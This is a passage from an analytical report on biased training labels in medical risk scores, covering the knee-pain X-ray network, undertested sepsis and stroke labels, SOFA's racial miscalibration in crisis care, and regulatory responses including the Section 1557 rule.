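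A conventional measure of accuracy would have favored the wrong label. As a check on their methods, Pierson and colleagues trained the same kind of network to predict the radiologists' grade, and it explained 87% of the variation in the grade. The network trained on pain explained only 16% of the variation in pain. That is more than the 10% explained by the grade, but a developer comparing 87% with 16% would probably choose to predict the grade. The resulting model would pass an audit against radiologists' readings but miss whatever those readings miss.

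The low figure for pain limits what a doctor can learn from the score about an individual patient, but it doesn't invalidate the racial comparison, because much of the variation in pain between individuals averages out over a large group.

### Pain from outside the knee

If the target outcome is painful damage that treating the knee could relieve, reported pain is an imperfect label too, because it includes pain from other sources. Pierson and colleagues note that life stress or social isolation could make the same physical ailment hurt more in one population than in another. People may also use the questionnaire differently, and no blood test can show whether one person's score of 80 means the same pain as another's 70. If any of these influences on reported pain differs by race among people with equally damaged knees, the label has differential measurement error and can't be trusted as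 a second outcome.

The choice of input limits this problem. Write reported pain as Y = K + O, where K is the part caused by the knee and O is everything else, and let X be the X-ray. The best prediction of pain from the image is

E[Y | X] = E[K | X] + E[O | X].

If the image contains no information about O, the last term is the same number for every patient. If stress added 5 points to one group's pain, the network could not assign those points to the right people, but a model that also used income, address or race could do so easily.

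The gap identity can be used to estimate how much knee-related pain the grade misses. Among patients with the same grade, the racial gap in reported pain was 9.7 points, and among those with the same network score, it was 6.1 points. Each figure combines a gap in knee-related pain with a gap in other pain. If the gap in other pain is the same in both comparisons, the difference of 3.6 points must come from the knee. The grade would then miss at least 3.6 points of knee-related pain, provided that Black patients don't have healthier knees than White patients with the same network score.

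The remaining 6.1 points may still include pain from inside the knee. X-rays show soft tissue poorly, and a better network might find more in the same images.

### Race in the image

An X-ray can contain information about the patient as well as the joint. Slides on the study from the National Academies therefore overstate the inference in stating that if pain is predictable from an image of the knee, the pain is in the knee. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that neural networks can accurately predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, across several types of scan, although human experts can't. Its researchers could not identify any image feature that explained this. Networks also pick up signals from the equipment, and *SHORTKIT-ML* cites a case in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fracture labels perfectly.

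A network that detects race can lower its training loss by predicting more pain for Black patients, whatever their knees look like. If this makes their predicted scores 2 points worse, Black patients with the same network score as White patients would have knees that are 2 points healthier. The grade would then miss only 1.6 points of knee-related pain, not 3.6. This can happen even if the network doesn't recognize race outright, because it would associate any harmless feature that is more common in Black patients' X-rays with some of their extra pain from other sources.

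To check whether the network detected only group membership, Pierson and colleagues tested whether its score still predicted pain among people of the same race, income group and education. It did, with a coefficient of 0.83 compared with 0.94 before these controls. A score based only on group membership would not predict pain within a group, so the result rules out that explanation. It does not rule out a network that detects both damage and race.

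The remaining gap of 6.1 points is somewhat better evidence. A well-trained network that could identify race perfectly would have learned the whole racial difference in pain, leaving no gap between patients with equal scores. So this network used race only partly, if at all.

The score still predicted pain after the researchers controlled for age, sex, body mass index, past knee injury and recruitment site, among other characteristics, though the coefficient fell to 0.77. Maps showed that the image regions that most influenced the predictions were in and around the joint. These checks make it unlikely that stray marks or body weight explain the whole effect, but they don't measure how much of the 43% comes from race.

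### Two readings of the diversity experiment

Pierson and colleagues attribute much of the network's success to its diverse training data. To test this, they trained one network without any Black patients and five others on sets of the same size that left out random non-Black patients instead. The grade explained 9% of the racial gap. The network trained without Black patients explained 2.3 times as much (about 21%), while the other five averaged 4.9 times as much (about 44%). Removing lower-income or less-educated patients had similar effects.

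Their explanation is that some features cause pain mainly in Black patients, so a network must be trained on those patients to learn those features. The same drop could also occur because a network trained without Black patients can't learn that Black patients report more pain. Excluding these patients removes both the medical signal and the racial shortcut.

The 21% is therefore the more secure figure, and it is more than twice what the grade explained. That network learned which features predict pain in a nearly all-White group, then found more of those features in Black patients' knees. A network trained only on Black patients would help to interpret the rest, because it could learn which features predict their pain but could not learn differences between races. The training data included only about 490 Black patients, so this would require a larger study.

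### Critiques and outside evidence

Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that the study gives no causal explanation for its claim that the pain comes from the knee. The study's researchers concede that they could not tell which features the network uses. The 19 features that radiologists had scored accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, and controlling for them didn't weaken the link between the predictions and pain, which suggests that the network found something new. However, most of these features were scored only in participants who developed a grade of at least 2 in one knee, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. Some of the "new" signal could be ordinary spurs or bone changes that nobody had recorded in mild cases.

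Grote and Keeling also consider whether such a network may be less accurate for White patients than for Black patients, though they call this speculative. Even if it were, pain prediction for White patients would not be worse than it is now, because the network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did in both Black and non-Black patients, and in every income and education group.

Before the study, Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018) had suggested in *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* that the link between X-rays and pain is weak partly because standard readings omit painful features. They tested computer-measured features in a different group of patients. *Are There Racial Disparities in Knee Symptoms and Articular Cartilage Damage* adds evidence that doesn't depend on X-rays, from people about to have surgery for a torn meniscus, the pad of cartilage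 that cushions the knee. A modest racial disparity in pain, function and cartilage damage remained after adjustment for other differences between Black and White patients. This fits the view that some of the gap in pain comes from the joint, although people who reach surgery are a selected group.

The claim most needs a test in new patients. Pierson and colleagues came closest by training the network on four of the five recruitment sites and testing it on the fifth, in rotation. On average, the network explained 31% of the racial gap at the unseen site, compared with 7% for the grade. This advantage was smaller than in the main result, and all five sites belonged to one study with one imaging protocol. Replication is hard because, according to the National Academies slides, every hospital has X-rays with radiologists' readings, but few have X-rays matched to patients' reports of pain. A hospital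 collection such as the *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024) could provide a test if its images can be linked to such reports.

### Who would qualify for surgery

Pierson and colleagues also simulated how the new measure might change access to knee replacement. Under the existing rule, they counted a knee as potentially eligible if it had a grade of at least 3 and the patient had severe pain. The alternative rule replaced the grade with the network's category and classed the same number of knees as severe.

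| Group | Eligible by grade | Eligible by network | In severe pain but ineligible, by grade | In severe pain but ineligible, by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 11% | 22% | 51% | 40% |
| Lower-income patients | 10% | 13% | 36% | 34% |
| Patients without a college degree | 9% | 14% | 38% | 33% |

The percentages refer to knees. The doubling for Black patients follows partly from the eligibility rule, which requires a knee to be both painful and severe. Because the researchers trained the network to predict pain, the knees it rates as severe will tend to include more painful ones than the knees radiologists grade as severe. The simulation therefore isn't independent evidence that the newly eligible patients have damage a surgeon could fix.

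The researchers call this analysis speculative, since they could not observe how surgeons and patients reached their decisions. In their data, Black patients' odds of knee surgery were 0.78 times those of other patients, and their odds of taking opioids were 2.17 times as high. A stricter X-ray requirement may contribute to both differences, but patients' preferences matter too. *Are There Racial Disparities in Knee Symptoms and Articular Cartilage Damage* cites research in which Black patients with knee osteoarthritis were less likely to consider knee replacement and expected less from it.

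Knee replacement usually relieves pain, but Pierson and colleagues know of no trial showing that the benefit depends on how the X-ray looks. A trial would be most informative in patients with severe pain, a low grade and a bad network score. If it randomly offered some of them surgery and the surgery relieved their pain, that would be good evidence that the network's score reflects treatable damage not captured by the grade.

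## Emergency and intensive care: missing tests and diagnoses, and death as the check

Every patient in the knee study had an X-ray, but emergency doctors choose whom to test, and a disease they don't test for usually goes unrecorded. Hospitals do record almost every patient death, so researchers have used deaths to check scores for the critically ill.

### Predicting a stroke or a stroke diagnosis

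Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, trained a model to predict stroke from emergency patients' records. Accidental injury, colon cancer screening and sinusitis were significant predictors. Wang and colleagues, who use the example in their bias checklist, explain that these entries indicate heavy use of health care and have little to do with stroke.

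People who get screened for cancer or see a doctor about blocked sinuses are more likely to have a stroke diagnosed and recorded. Suppose 2% of both frequent and infrequent users of care have a stroke, but the records capture 90% of strokes in frequent users and 60% in infrequent users. The recorded rates are then 1.8% and 1.2%, so a model trained on these records will wrongly associate a past screening with a 50% higher risk of stroke.

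Some of these links could be partly biological. A fall, for example, may result from an earlier stroke that nobody noticed. It is hard to think of a biological explanation for the link with colon cancer screening.

If a hospital used such a score to decide whom to scan, it would find more strokes in patients who use care often and keep missing them in everyone else. The next model would then learn from those records. Any group that uses less care would get scores that are too low.

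Direct evidence shows that stroke records are less complete for Black patients. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, report that Florida emergency departments were about twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in a non-Black patient, mostly because doctors tested Black patients less often. This could be studied because later records can reveal a stroke that the first doctor missed. But the ratio alone doesn't show how much error there is in the labels. If doctors missed 4% of strokes in Black patients and 2% in others, the labels would be nearly as complete for Black patients as for others. If they missed 40% and 20%, the share of strokes recorded would be a quarter lower for Black patients.

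### Untested patients counted as healthy

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows the problem most clearly. Several common definitions of sepsis require a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, so a patient who never had one is negative by definition. In the notation used so far, let T be 1 if the patient has the disease, and let L be 1 if a doctor orders the test. If the test is always right, the recorded outcome is

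Y = T × L.

Developers could train only on tested patients, for whom Y = T. They often avoid this because it discards most of the data and the model may not work for the untested patients it is supposed to help with.

In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) built a causal model of these labels. In the model, a patient's characteristics affect both the risk of disease and the doctor's decision to test. Group membership can also affect that decision, even among patients with the same characteristics. They call any difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship", and a difference among patients at equal risk "undertesting". A hospital might reasonably test one group less often because the disease is rarer in it, but with undertesting, equally sick patients have unequal chances of being recorded as sick.

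### When unequal testing distorts a score

Chang and colleagues then asked when such labels make a score rank one group's patients less accurately than another's. They compared the AUC between groups. They also compared the chance that a sick patient in group a ranks above a healthy patient in group b with the chance that a sick patient in group b ranks above a healthy patient in group a.

If both groups have the same mix of characteristics, and the same risk given those characteristics, undertesting one group creates no gap in accuracy between them. A model that doesn't use group membership gives patients with the same characteristics the same score, so it underestimates risk equally in both groups. An auditor who used the same test-based labels would still find a spurious gap, because the undertested group would have fewer recorded cases at every score.

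If the groups differ in their characteristics, the result depends on which group doctors undertest. In this invented example, everyone in group a has moderate symptoms and everyone in group b has severe ones.

| | Group a, moderate symptoms | Group b, severe symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 20% | 30% |
| Recorded risk if doctors test 90% of group a and 50% of group b | 18% | 15% |
| Recorded risk if doctors test 50% of group a and 90% of group b | 10% | 27% |

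The model ranks patients with severe symptoms below patients with moderate ones when doctors undertest the high-risk group, but it ranks them correctly when doctors undertest the low-risk group.

The researchers' simulations showed the same pattern. They created patients with ten characteristics and gave the disease to everyone whose severity was at least 5. They then raised the severity threshold for testing one group from 5 to 7. When this was the high-risk group, the gaps in accuracy grew steadily. When it was the low-risk group, the AUC gap never exceeded 0.01, even when doctors missed nearly all of its cases. The low-risk group had so few cases that losing them hardly changed what the model learned.

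"Small" here refers only to ranking. In the last row of the table, the order is right, but group a's scores are half the true risk. A hospital with a cut-off of 15% would turn away group a patients whose true risk was 20%.

The disease can also cause different symptoms in different groups, as heart attacks may in women and men. Chang and colleagues prove that there need be no gap if, within each group, doctors weigh each symptom by how strongly it indicates the disease. The missed cases are then always the ones at lowest risk, so the ranking of patients by risk stays the same. If doctors instead look for men's typical symptoms in everyone, they will miss some women at very high risk. In the simulations, the gaps widened as the signs of disease in one group moved further from the signs that doctors tested for.

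The proofs assume that the disease is perfectly predictable from the patient's characteristics and that doctors mostly follow strict thresholds. Real testing is less regular, and the researchers say it is unclear how far these assumptions hold.

### Testing rates at two hospitals

In the same paper, Chang and colleagues found that Black patients at a Boston hospital were less likely than White patients to get most of the common tests they examined. They did not adjust for differences in illness, so the gap might have been justified. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared matched emergency visits at that hospital and at one in Michigan. Each pair matched a Black patient's visit to that of a White patient with the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency on arrival).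 Matching left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan.

The table gives the share of matched visits that included each test, with differences in percentage points.

| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference, Boston | Difference, Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
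| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 | −2.2 |

Matching explained most of the original difference, which was 9.1 points for blood counts in Boston. The remaining gap was small but similar at both hospitals. Nurses may rate Black patients as less urgent, but matching without the triage score gave similar results.

Blood cultures matter most for sepsis labels, and Black patients in Boston were about 8% less likely to get one. If the cultures that were never done would have found infections as often as the others did, a recorded risk of 10% in White patients would correspond to about 9.2% in equally sick Black patients. This error is much smaller than those in most of the simulations.

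Unlike the other tests, troponin tests were more common among Black patients. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks, so heart attack records at these hospitals may be slightly more complete for Black patients. A developer who assumed that every label understates illness in Black patients could therefore correct this one in the wrong direction.

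The study can't show, as its authors acknowledge, whether doctors tested Black patients too little or White patients too much. This matters for the labels because testing someone with almost no chance of disease will rarely add a case to the data.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, compared a model's estimates of heart attack risk with doctors' decisions to test. Doctors seem to make two kinds of mistake, as they tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and failed to test others whose risk was high. The researchers suggest that doctors give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. If so, missed cases could change how a score ranks patients.

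The model might have been wrong about the untested patients, since doctors can see things that the records leave out. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the patients' later health to look for heart attacks that doctors had missed. They also compared otherwise similar patients who arrived during emergency shifts with different testing rates, and this confirmed their findings. A developer could also use later outcomes to check labels, but a missed case shows up only if the patient returns to a hospital or dies. If one group returns less often, more of its missed cases will stay hidden.

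### Correcting the labels of untested patients

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a way to train on all patients without counting the untested ones as healthy. It works as follows:

1. Train a model of disease risk on tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's chance of getting tested, using group membership as well as the other inputs.
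3. Give tested patients their actual result as a label, and give untested patients their currently estimated risk.
4. Retrain the risk model on everyone.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

Write q for the label from step 3, p for the new estimate of risk, and l for the estimated chance of a test. With ℓ as the usual penalty for a wrong probability, each patient contributes

ℓ(q, p) + q × ℓ(Y, p × l).

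The first term keeps the new estimate close to the label. The second compares the recorded outcome with the chance that the patient would both have the disease and get tested. For an untested patient, Y is 0, so this term lowers the estimate, and by more when a test was likely. For an untested patient considered alone, with a current estimate of 30%, one round of the procedure would lower the estimate to about 24% if the patient had a 90% chance of a test, but only to about 29% if the chance was 10%. Patients whom doctors rarely test therefore move up in the ranking relative to patients whom they usually test.

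This adjustment is a deliberate offset that uses no new evidence, because under the method's assumptions a missing result gives no information about an untested patient's disease. The scores are therefore better for ranking patients than for estimating their risk.

Chang and Wiens tested the method on simulated patients. In the main setting, doctors tested a quarter of all patients, and they tested one group twice as often as the other, although the disease was half as common in that group. The researchers measured bias as the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot the share of sick patients a score correctly flags against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. An area of 0 means the score works equally well in both groups.

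Counting untested patients as healthy gave a median AUC of 0.657. The new method raised it to 0.787, with a median gap of 0.030 between the groups. Training on tested patients alone gave a higher AUC, 0.815, but its results depended heavily on how the disease was related to the inputs. In the worst case, its AUC fell to 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method.

The researchers also used real records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as true, then hid some of them according to simulated testing rules. The new method reached a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained with no diagnoses hidden. Its gap between Black and White patients was 0.105. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps, though one of those three ranked patients worse than chance.

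These tests favor the method because the simulated doctors based their decisions on information that was also in the data. A real doctor might order a culture because a patient looks gray and is shivering, which may not be in the data. Tested patients are then sicker than untested patients with the same records, so the model from step 1 overestimates the risk of the untested. Repetition would not reveal this error, and a hospital couldn't check the result without testing some of the patients its doctors had chosen not to test.

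### Severity scores and hospital deaths

Using death as the outcome avoids most of these problems, since nobody has to suspect it or order a test for it. Death was also the outcome that mattered in plans for rationing intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic. Crisis standards of care are rules for deciding who gets a bed or a ventilator when there aren't enough. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, most of them rank patients by their chance of surviving the hospital stay, estimated from the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. SOFA adds up points for poor function of the lungs, liver, kidneys, brain, circulation and blood clotting, and patients with more points get lower priority.

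Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, checked SOFA and a more detailed score, LAPS2, against in-hospital deaths among Black and White patients admitted to 27 hospitals with sepsis or acute respiratory failure. LAPS2 was better calibrated, but both scores overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients.

The care-management score harmed Black patients by making them look too healthy for extra help. SOFA would instead harm them by overestimating their risk of death, so a Black patient would need a better chance of survival than a White patient to get the same priority.

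In the researchers' simulation, 81.6% of Black patients fell into the lower-priority categories, and 9.4% of all Black patients were placed there by mistake, since their observed mortality warranted the highest priority. The 81.6% is little evidence of bias without the equivalent figure for White patients, but the 9.4% is more useful. If no Black patient was in the top category by mistake, an accurate score would have put 27.8% of Black patients there instead of 18.4%, an increase of about half.

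The study used records of patients treated under normal conditions, so nobody in it lost a ventilator. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, no hospital had yet had to use its crisis standards when the study came out.

Other audits that checked scores against deaths found errors in the same direction. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (2021) covers a separate, regionally diverse set of patients who all needed critical care. Black patients again died less often than White patients with the same SOFA score, across the range of scores. The study controlled for hospital, so the result doesn't simply reflect Black and White patients going to different hospitals. Indiana CTSI's *Crisis Standards of Care* summarizes a study of more than 166,000 patient episodes in which three severity scores all predicted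 too many deaths, particularly for Hispanic and Black patients.

Several studies that seem to bear on the same question answer a different one, because their main results compare priority across groups without asking who died:

- *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (2021) found no significant association between race or ethnicity and priority among 1,127 patients in two hospitals.
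- *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (2022) found nearly twice the share of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with all other patients, among 498 adults in intensive care.
- *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (2021) found that Black patients at the five hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System had greater odds of a high score.

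A group that arrives sicker should have higher scores, so the last two results don't prove that a score is biased. The lack of an association in the first result doesn't prove that a score is fair either, because equal priority would be wrong if one group had better chances of survival.

### Why SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients

Label bias is an unlikely explanation, because doctors set SOFA's points by agreement instead of fitting them to a training label. The inputs are a more likely cause.

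Creatinine may be one cause of SOFA's racial miscalibration. The score gives points for high creatinine, which may overstate kidney disease in Black patients. When Ashana and colleagues removed creatinine from the score, the miscalibration shrank. Long-standing kidney disease, which is more common in Black patients, could also contribute if it adds points but raises the risk of death in the next few weeks less than sudden kidney failure does.

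Another possible cause is that SOFA leaves out age. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025), a study of 7,660 severely ill patients at 22 hospitals, found that each decade of age raised the risk of death by as much as 2.6 SOFA points. In the Boston emergency department, the median age of Black patients was nine years lower than that of White patients. If the difference was similar in intensive care, ignoring age would make Black patients look sicker by about 2.3 points. Adding age to SOFA improved calibration among Black, White and Hispanic patients, but disparities remained.

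Both remedies are simple, and showing that they helped required an outcome outside the score. Comparing SOFA with other measures of organ function would not have worked, because the kidney points would have agreed with a creatinine reading.

### What a death rate leaves open

Deaths depend on treatment as well as illness, so SOFA's apparent overestimate for Black patients could mean they got better care than White patients with the same score. The evidence on access and testing makes this unlikely. If Black patients got worse care, fewer of them would have died under equal care, so the audits understate the gap.

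Admission also affects who is in the data. Among the matched emergency visits in Boston, the hospital admitted 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of Black patients. The audits found that Black patients died less often than White patients with the same score. We would expect the opposite if Black patients had to be sicker to be admitted.

Death in the hospital is a less even measure across racial groups than death itself, because it misses patients who die after discharge. Suppose 20% of Black patients and 20% of White patients with the same score die within a month, but a quarter of the dying White patients and a tenth of the dying Black patients go home or to a hospice first. The hospital death rates would then be 15% for White patients and 18% for Black patients, even though the true rates are equal. Decisions to withdraw life support can also change whether a patient dies before or after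 discharge. Counting all deaths within a fixed period avoids the discharge problem. *Performance of crisis standards of care guidelines* counted deaths within 28 days. It found that adding patients' other illnesses to SOFA improved predictions a little overall, but the combined rule predicted deaths slightly less well for Black patients than for White patients.

Using deaths from one disease would bring back the problem of missed diagnoses. If a doctor never recognized a patient's stroke, the death certificate may not mention it either. Only death from any cause is almost free of this error, but it includes many deaths unrelated to the score's purpose.

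Outside intensive care, deaths are often too rare to serve as a check. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting that one group's death rate is a fifth higher than another's at the same score. With death rates of 20% and 24%, this takes about 1,700 patients per group. With rates of 0.5% and 0.6%, which might be typical of a program for middle-aged outpatients, it takes about 86,000.

The most serious problem is that the risk of death is not the same as need. In a mortality audit, a patient who survives a stroke but can no longer speak counts as a good outcome, as does a patient with lifelong knee pain. Even for ventilators, which are meant to keep patients alive, a hospital needs to know how much the treatment would raise each patient's chance of survival, as well as the chance itself. A patient with a 95% chance of surviving with a ventilator and 90% without one gains 5 percentage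 points from it. Another patient, with chances of 60% and 5%, gains 55. Crisis standards that rank patients by chance of survival would favor the first patient, even if the score they used predicted deaths perfectly in every racial group.

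## What developers, health systems and regulators did about biased labels

The day after the audit appeared in 2019, New York officials wrote to the company behind the care-management score, telling it to prove that the score was not racially biased or stop using the score. Federal law now also requires American hospitals to look for discrimination in the scores they use. That requirement starts with a score's inputs, but the main fault in the care-management score was its label.

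### The letters of 2019

New York's financial services and health departments wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the score as Impact Pro. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* reports that the letter was the first step in an investigation, and that the departments argued that state law forbids insurers to rely on, produce or promote a discriminatory algorithm. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes the officials as calling the results unlawful "whether intentional or not".

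The officials objected that Optum's score underestimated Black patients' health needs. Black and White patients with equal scores went on to have nearly equal costs, but that did not answer their objection, which was about health needs. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the officials blaming the score's reliance on "historic spending". This was imprecise, because past spending was one of the inputs but the training label was future spending. If Optum had only removed past spending from the inputs, the score would still have ranked patients by what they were likely to cost.

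In December 2019, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked five leading health insurers, the Federal Trade Commission and the agency that runs Medicare what they were doing to reduce bias in health care algorithms (Park, 2019, *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*). It made sense to write to UnitedHealth's competitors too, because the whole industry usually used cost as the label.

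By then, the manufacturer, Optum, had confirmed the racial gap in its own national data and helped test a new label that reduced the gap by 84%. The experiment showed that Optum could build a fairer score, but not which version hospitals received. A hospital that uses the product should ask which outcome the current version predicts, then compare the health of its own Black and White patients who have equal scores.

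### The Algorithmic Bias Playbook

Obermeyer and several colleagues turned the audit into a general procedure for health systems and insurers in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business published in 2021. It calls the target outcome the "ideal target" and the training label the "actual target". The procedure works as follows:

1. List every algorithm the organization uses.
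2. For each one, name the ideal target.
3. Find out the actual target and compare the two.
4. Test by group whether people with the same score have the same average value of the ideal target.
5. If they don't, retrain the algorithm on a better label or stop using it.

Bembeneck, Nissan and Obermeyer (2021) give more detail about the first step in *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, an article for the Brookings Institution. They recommend that one person, whom they call a steward, take responsibility for algorithmic bias, with enough authority to change decisions and a diverse group of advisers from inside and outside the organization. The steward's team keeps an inventory with the source, owner, purpose, actual target and population of each algorithm. For two scores from earlier sections, a hospital's entries might look like this:

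| | Care-management score | Readmission score |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Commercial vendor | Published formula |
| Owner | Head of the care-management program | Head of discharge planning |
| Ideal target | Need for care next year | Getting worse at home after discharge |
| Actual target | Total cost next year | Readmission within 30 days |
| Population | Primary care patients | Patients leaving the hospital |

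Filling in the two target rows takes no statistics and can reveal a problem before anyone analyzes data. A patient who gets worse at home but can't return to the hospital counts as a success under the readmission label. If this happens more often in one group, the label has differential measurement error.

The fourth step is harder, because the hospital needs data on what happened to patients who didn't come back. Suppose it telephones a random sample of discharged patients after 30 days. Among patients with a score of 20%, 20% of each group were readmitted, but the hospital learns from the calls that 30% of group a and 36% of group b got worse. The score passes the test for readmission, which it was built to predict, but fails it for getting worse, which the follow-up program is meant to prevent. However, the calls could create this gap if the sickest patients in group a are less likely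 to answer the phone than the sickest in group b.

The hospital could then retrain the score to predict a combination of readmissions, emergency visits and deaths, and check the result with a new round of calls. The check would be independent if the hospital kept the calls out of the training label.

Bembeneck and colleagues report that they later found bias in a wide range of other algorithms, nearly all of it caused by biased proxies. They had worked with health care organizations that came to them for help and with state law enforcement agencies. Organizations that ask for help may have more problems than most, or may be more careful, so we can't use these findings to estimate what share of all health risk scores have a biased label.

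The Brookings article also uses "label choice bias" more broadly than the 2019 audit did, to mean the harm from a mismatch between the ideal and actual targets. A hospital can train two models and compare which patients they select, but it needs data on the ideal target to measure this harm.

### Testing a score without opening the model

The Brookings article proposes that regulators use the same approach. They would ask what information an algorithm should ideally provide, and whether it provides that information accurately, both overall and for protected groups. A regulator would run two tests, each of which needs only a graph or a simple regression:

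- Compare the score with the outcome it was trained to predict, by group. This can detect unrepresentative training data or a model that works badly in a new population.
- Compare the score with the ideal target, by group. This can also detect a biased label.

The regulator needs people's scores, their groups and their outcomes, but not the formula that produces the scores. Companies could therefore keep their trade secrets, and regulators would not need a separate rule for every kind of input. The authors prefer this to detailed technical requirements, which they expect to go out of date quickly.

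Obermeyer and colleagues did the care-management audit without access to the manufacturer's formula, which shows that the approach can work. But they had a hospital's records of diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results, and a regulator with only insurance claims would have much less to compare the score with. The second test also requires the regulator to first find an outcome that is recorded about equally well in each group, so it is harder than the first, although the article describes them as equally simple. A regulator who adopted the proposal would have to publish the audit outcome for each type of score, along with the reasons for trusting it.

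To illustrate bias, the article compares a Black and a White patient who are equally sick. The algorithm is more likely to recommend extra care for the White patient. This example compares scores at equal illness, as separation does, and a score can fail that test while satisfying sufficiency. The table shows an invented disease score that is calibrated in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group a | Group b |
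|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 10% | 500, of whom 50 are sick | 800, of whom 80 are sick |
| People with a score of 30% | 500, of whom 150 are sick | 200, of whom 60 are sick |
| Share of sick people with the higher score | 75% | 43% |

A sick person in group a is much more likely to get the higher score, although each score means the same risk in both groups. A regulator who compared equally sick people would wrongly conclude that the score's predictions were biased against group b. This effect can't explain the care-management result, because Black patients were sicker on average. A score that matched the same level of illness in both groups would tend to rank Black patients above equally sick White patients, but the commercial score ranked them below.

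If a score fails the second test, the regulator still has to find out why. The article's solution is to bring the actual target closer to the ideal one. That would not have helped Asian Americans in the diabetes study, because the model had good labels but underestimated their risk by leaving out race and ethnicity. It would not help with SOFA either, because nobody fitted its points to a training label.

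### The section 1557 rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that these include tools for assessing health, recommending care and deciding who is eligible for it, but not tools for scheduling, staffing or medical coding. A tool need not be automated to be covered, and Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* gives a paper flowchart for triage as an example. A score that a hospital uses to choose patients for care management would almost certainly count.

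The regulation, which AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* and CustomsMobile (2024) reproduce, has three parts:

- Organizations that the law covers must not use these tools to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify any tool with an input that measures one of those characteristics.
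- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use.

The last two duties took effect in May 2025 and apply to organizations that use a score, not to companies that only sell one. In a letter about AI, the HHS Office for Civil Rights lists examples of reasonable efforts, such as reading published research, using AI safety registries and asking vendors about a tool's inputs. The office judges each case separately and may consider an organization's size and resources. The rule sets no schedule for repeating the checks.

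These duties still applied in late 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force, and it does not list the section on decision support tools among the void provisions. It is less clear how strictly HHS will enforce that section. Before the compliance date, the American College of Radiology reported that changing priorities, a reorganization and the removal of online guidance had made HHS's intentions less clear.

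### A score that leaves out race

The care-management score did not use race, but it did use age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it under the rule. The hospital would then have to reduce the risk of discrimination from the score's use, and the text does not limit this duty to discrimination based on the characteristics the score uses. On a natural reading, a hospital that identifies a score because it uses age must also address the risk that the score disadvantages Black patients.

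The hospital might never discover that risk. If it asks the vendor for a list of inputs, it will see age, sex, diagnoses and past costs, and may conclude that race is not an issue. The list does not show that the model predicts cost. Published research would help with this score, because the 2019 audit is famous, but not with a product that nobody has studied.

If a developer also dropped age and sex from the score, the duty to identify it might not apply. A lawyer could argue that some diagnoses measure disability, but unless that argument succeeded, only the general ban on discrimination would apply.

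Focusing on inputs can also draw attention to the wrong model. The diabetes model that used race had good labels and was well calibrated for every group, but a hospital would have to review it because it used race. A model that predicted spending from diagnoses and past bills could disadvantage Black patients more and receive less scrutiny. A requirement to list each score's training label as well as its inputs would address this.

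### Discrimination without intent

Nobody has shown that the manufacturer meant to disadvantage Black patients. Whether the general ban covers the score therefore depends partly on whether the law prohibits disparate impact, meaning unintended unequal effects.

On July 23, 2026, HHS announced a rule, effective immediately, that limits its enforcement of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to intentional discrimination. Title VI bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, and HHS regulations had interpreted this to include discriminatory effects, known as disparate impact. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when judging intent. Individuals already couldn't sue over disparate impact under Title VI because of a 2001 Supreme Court decision, according to LeadingAge.

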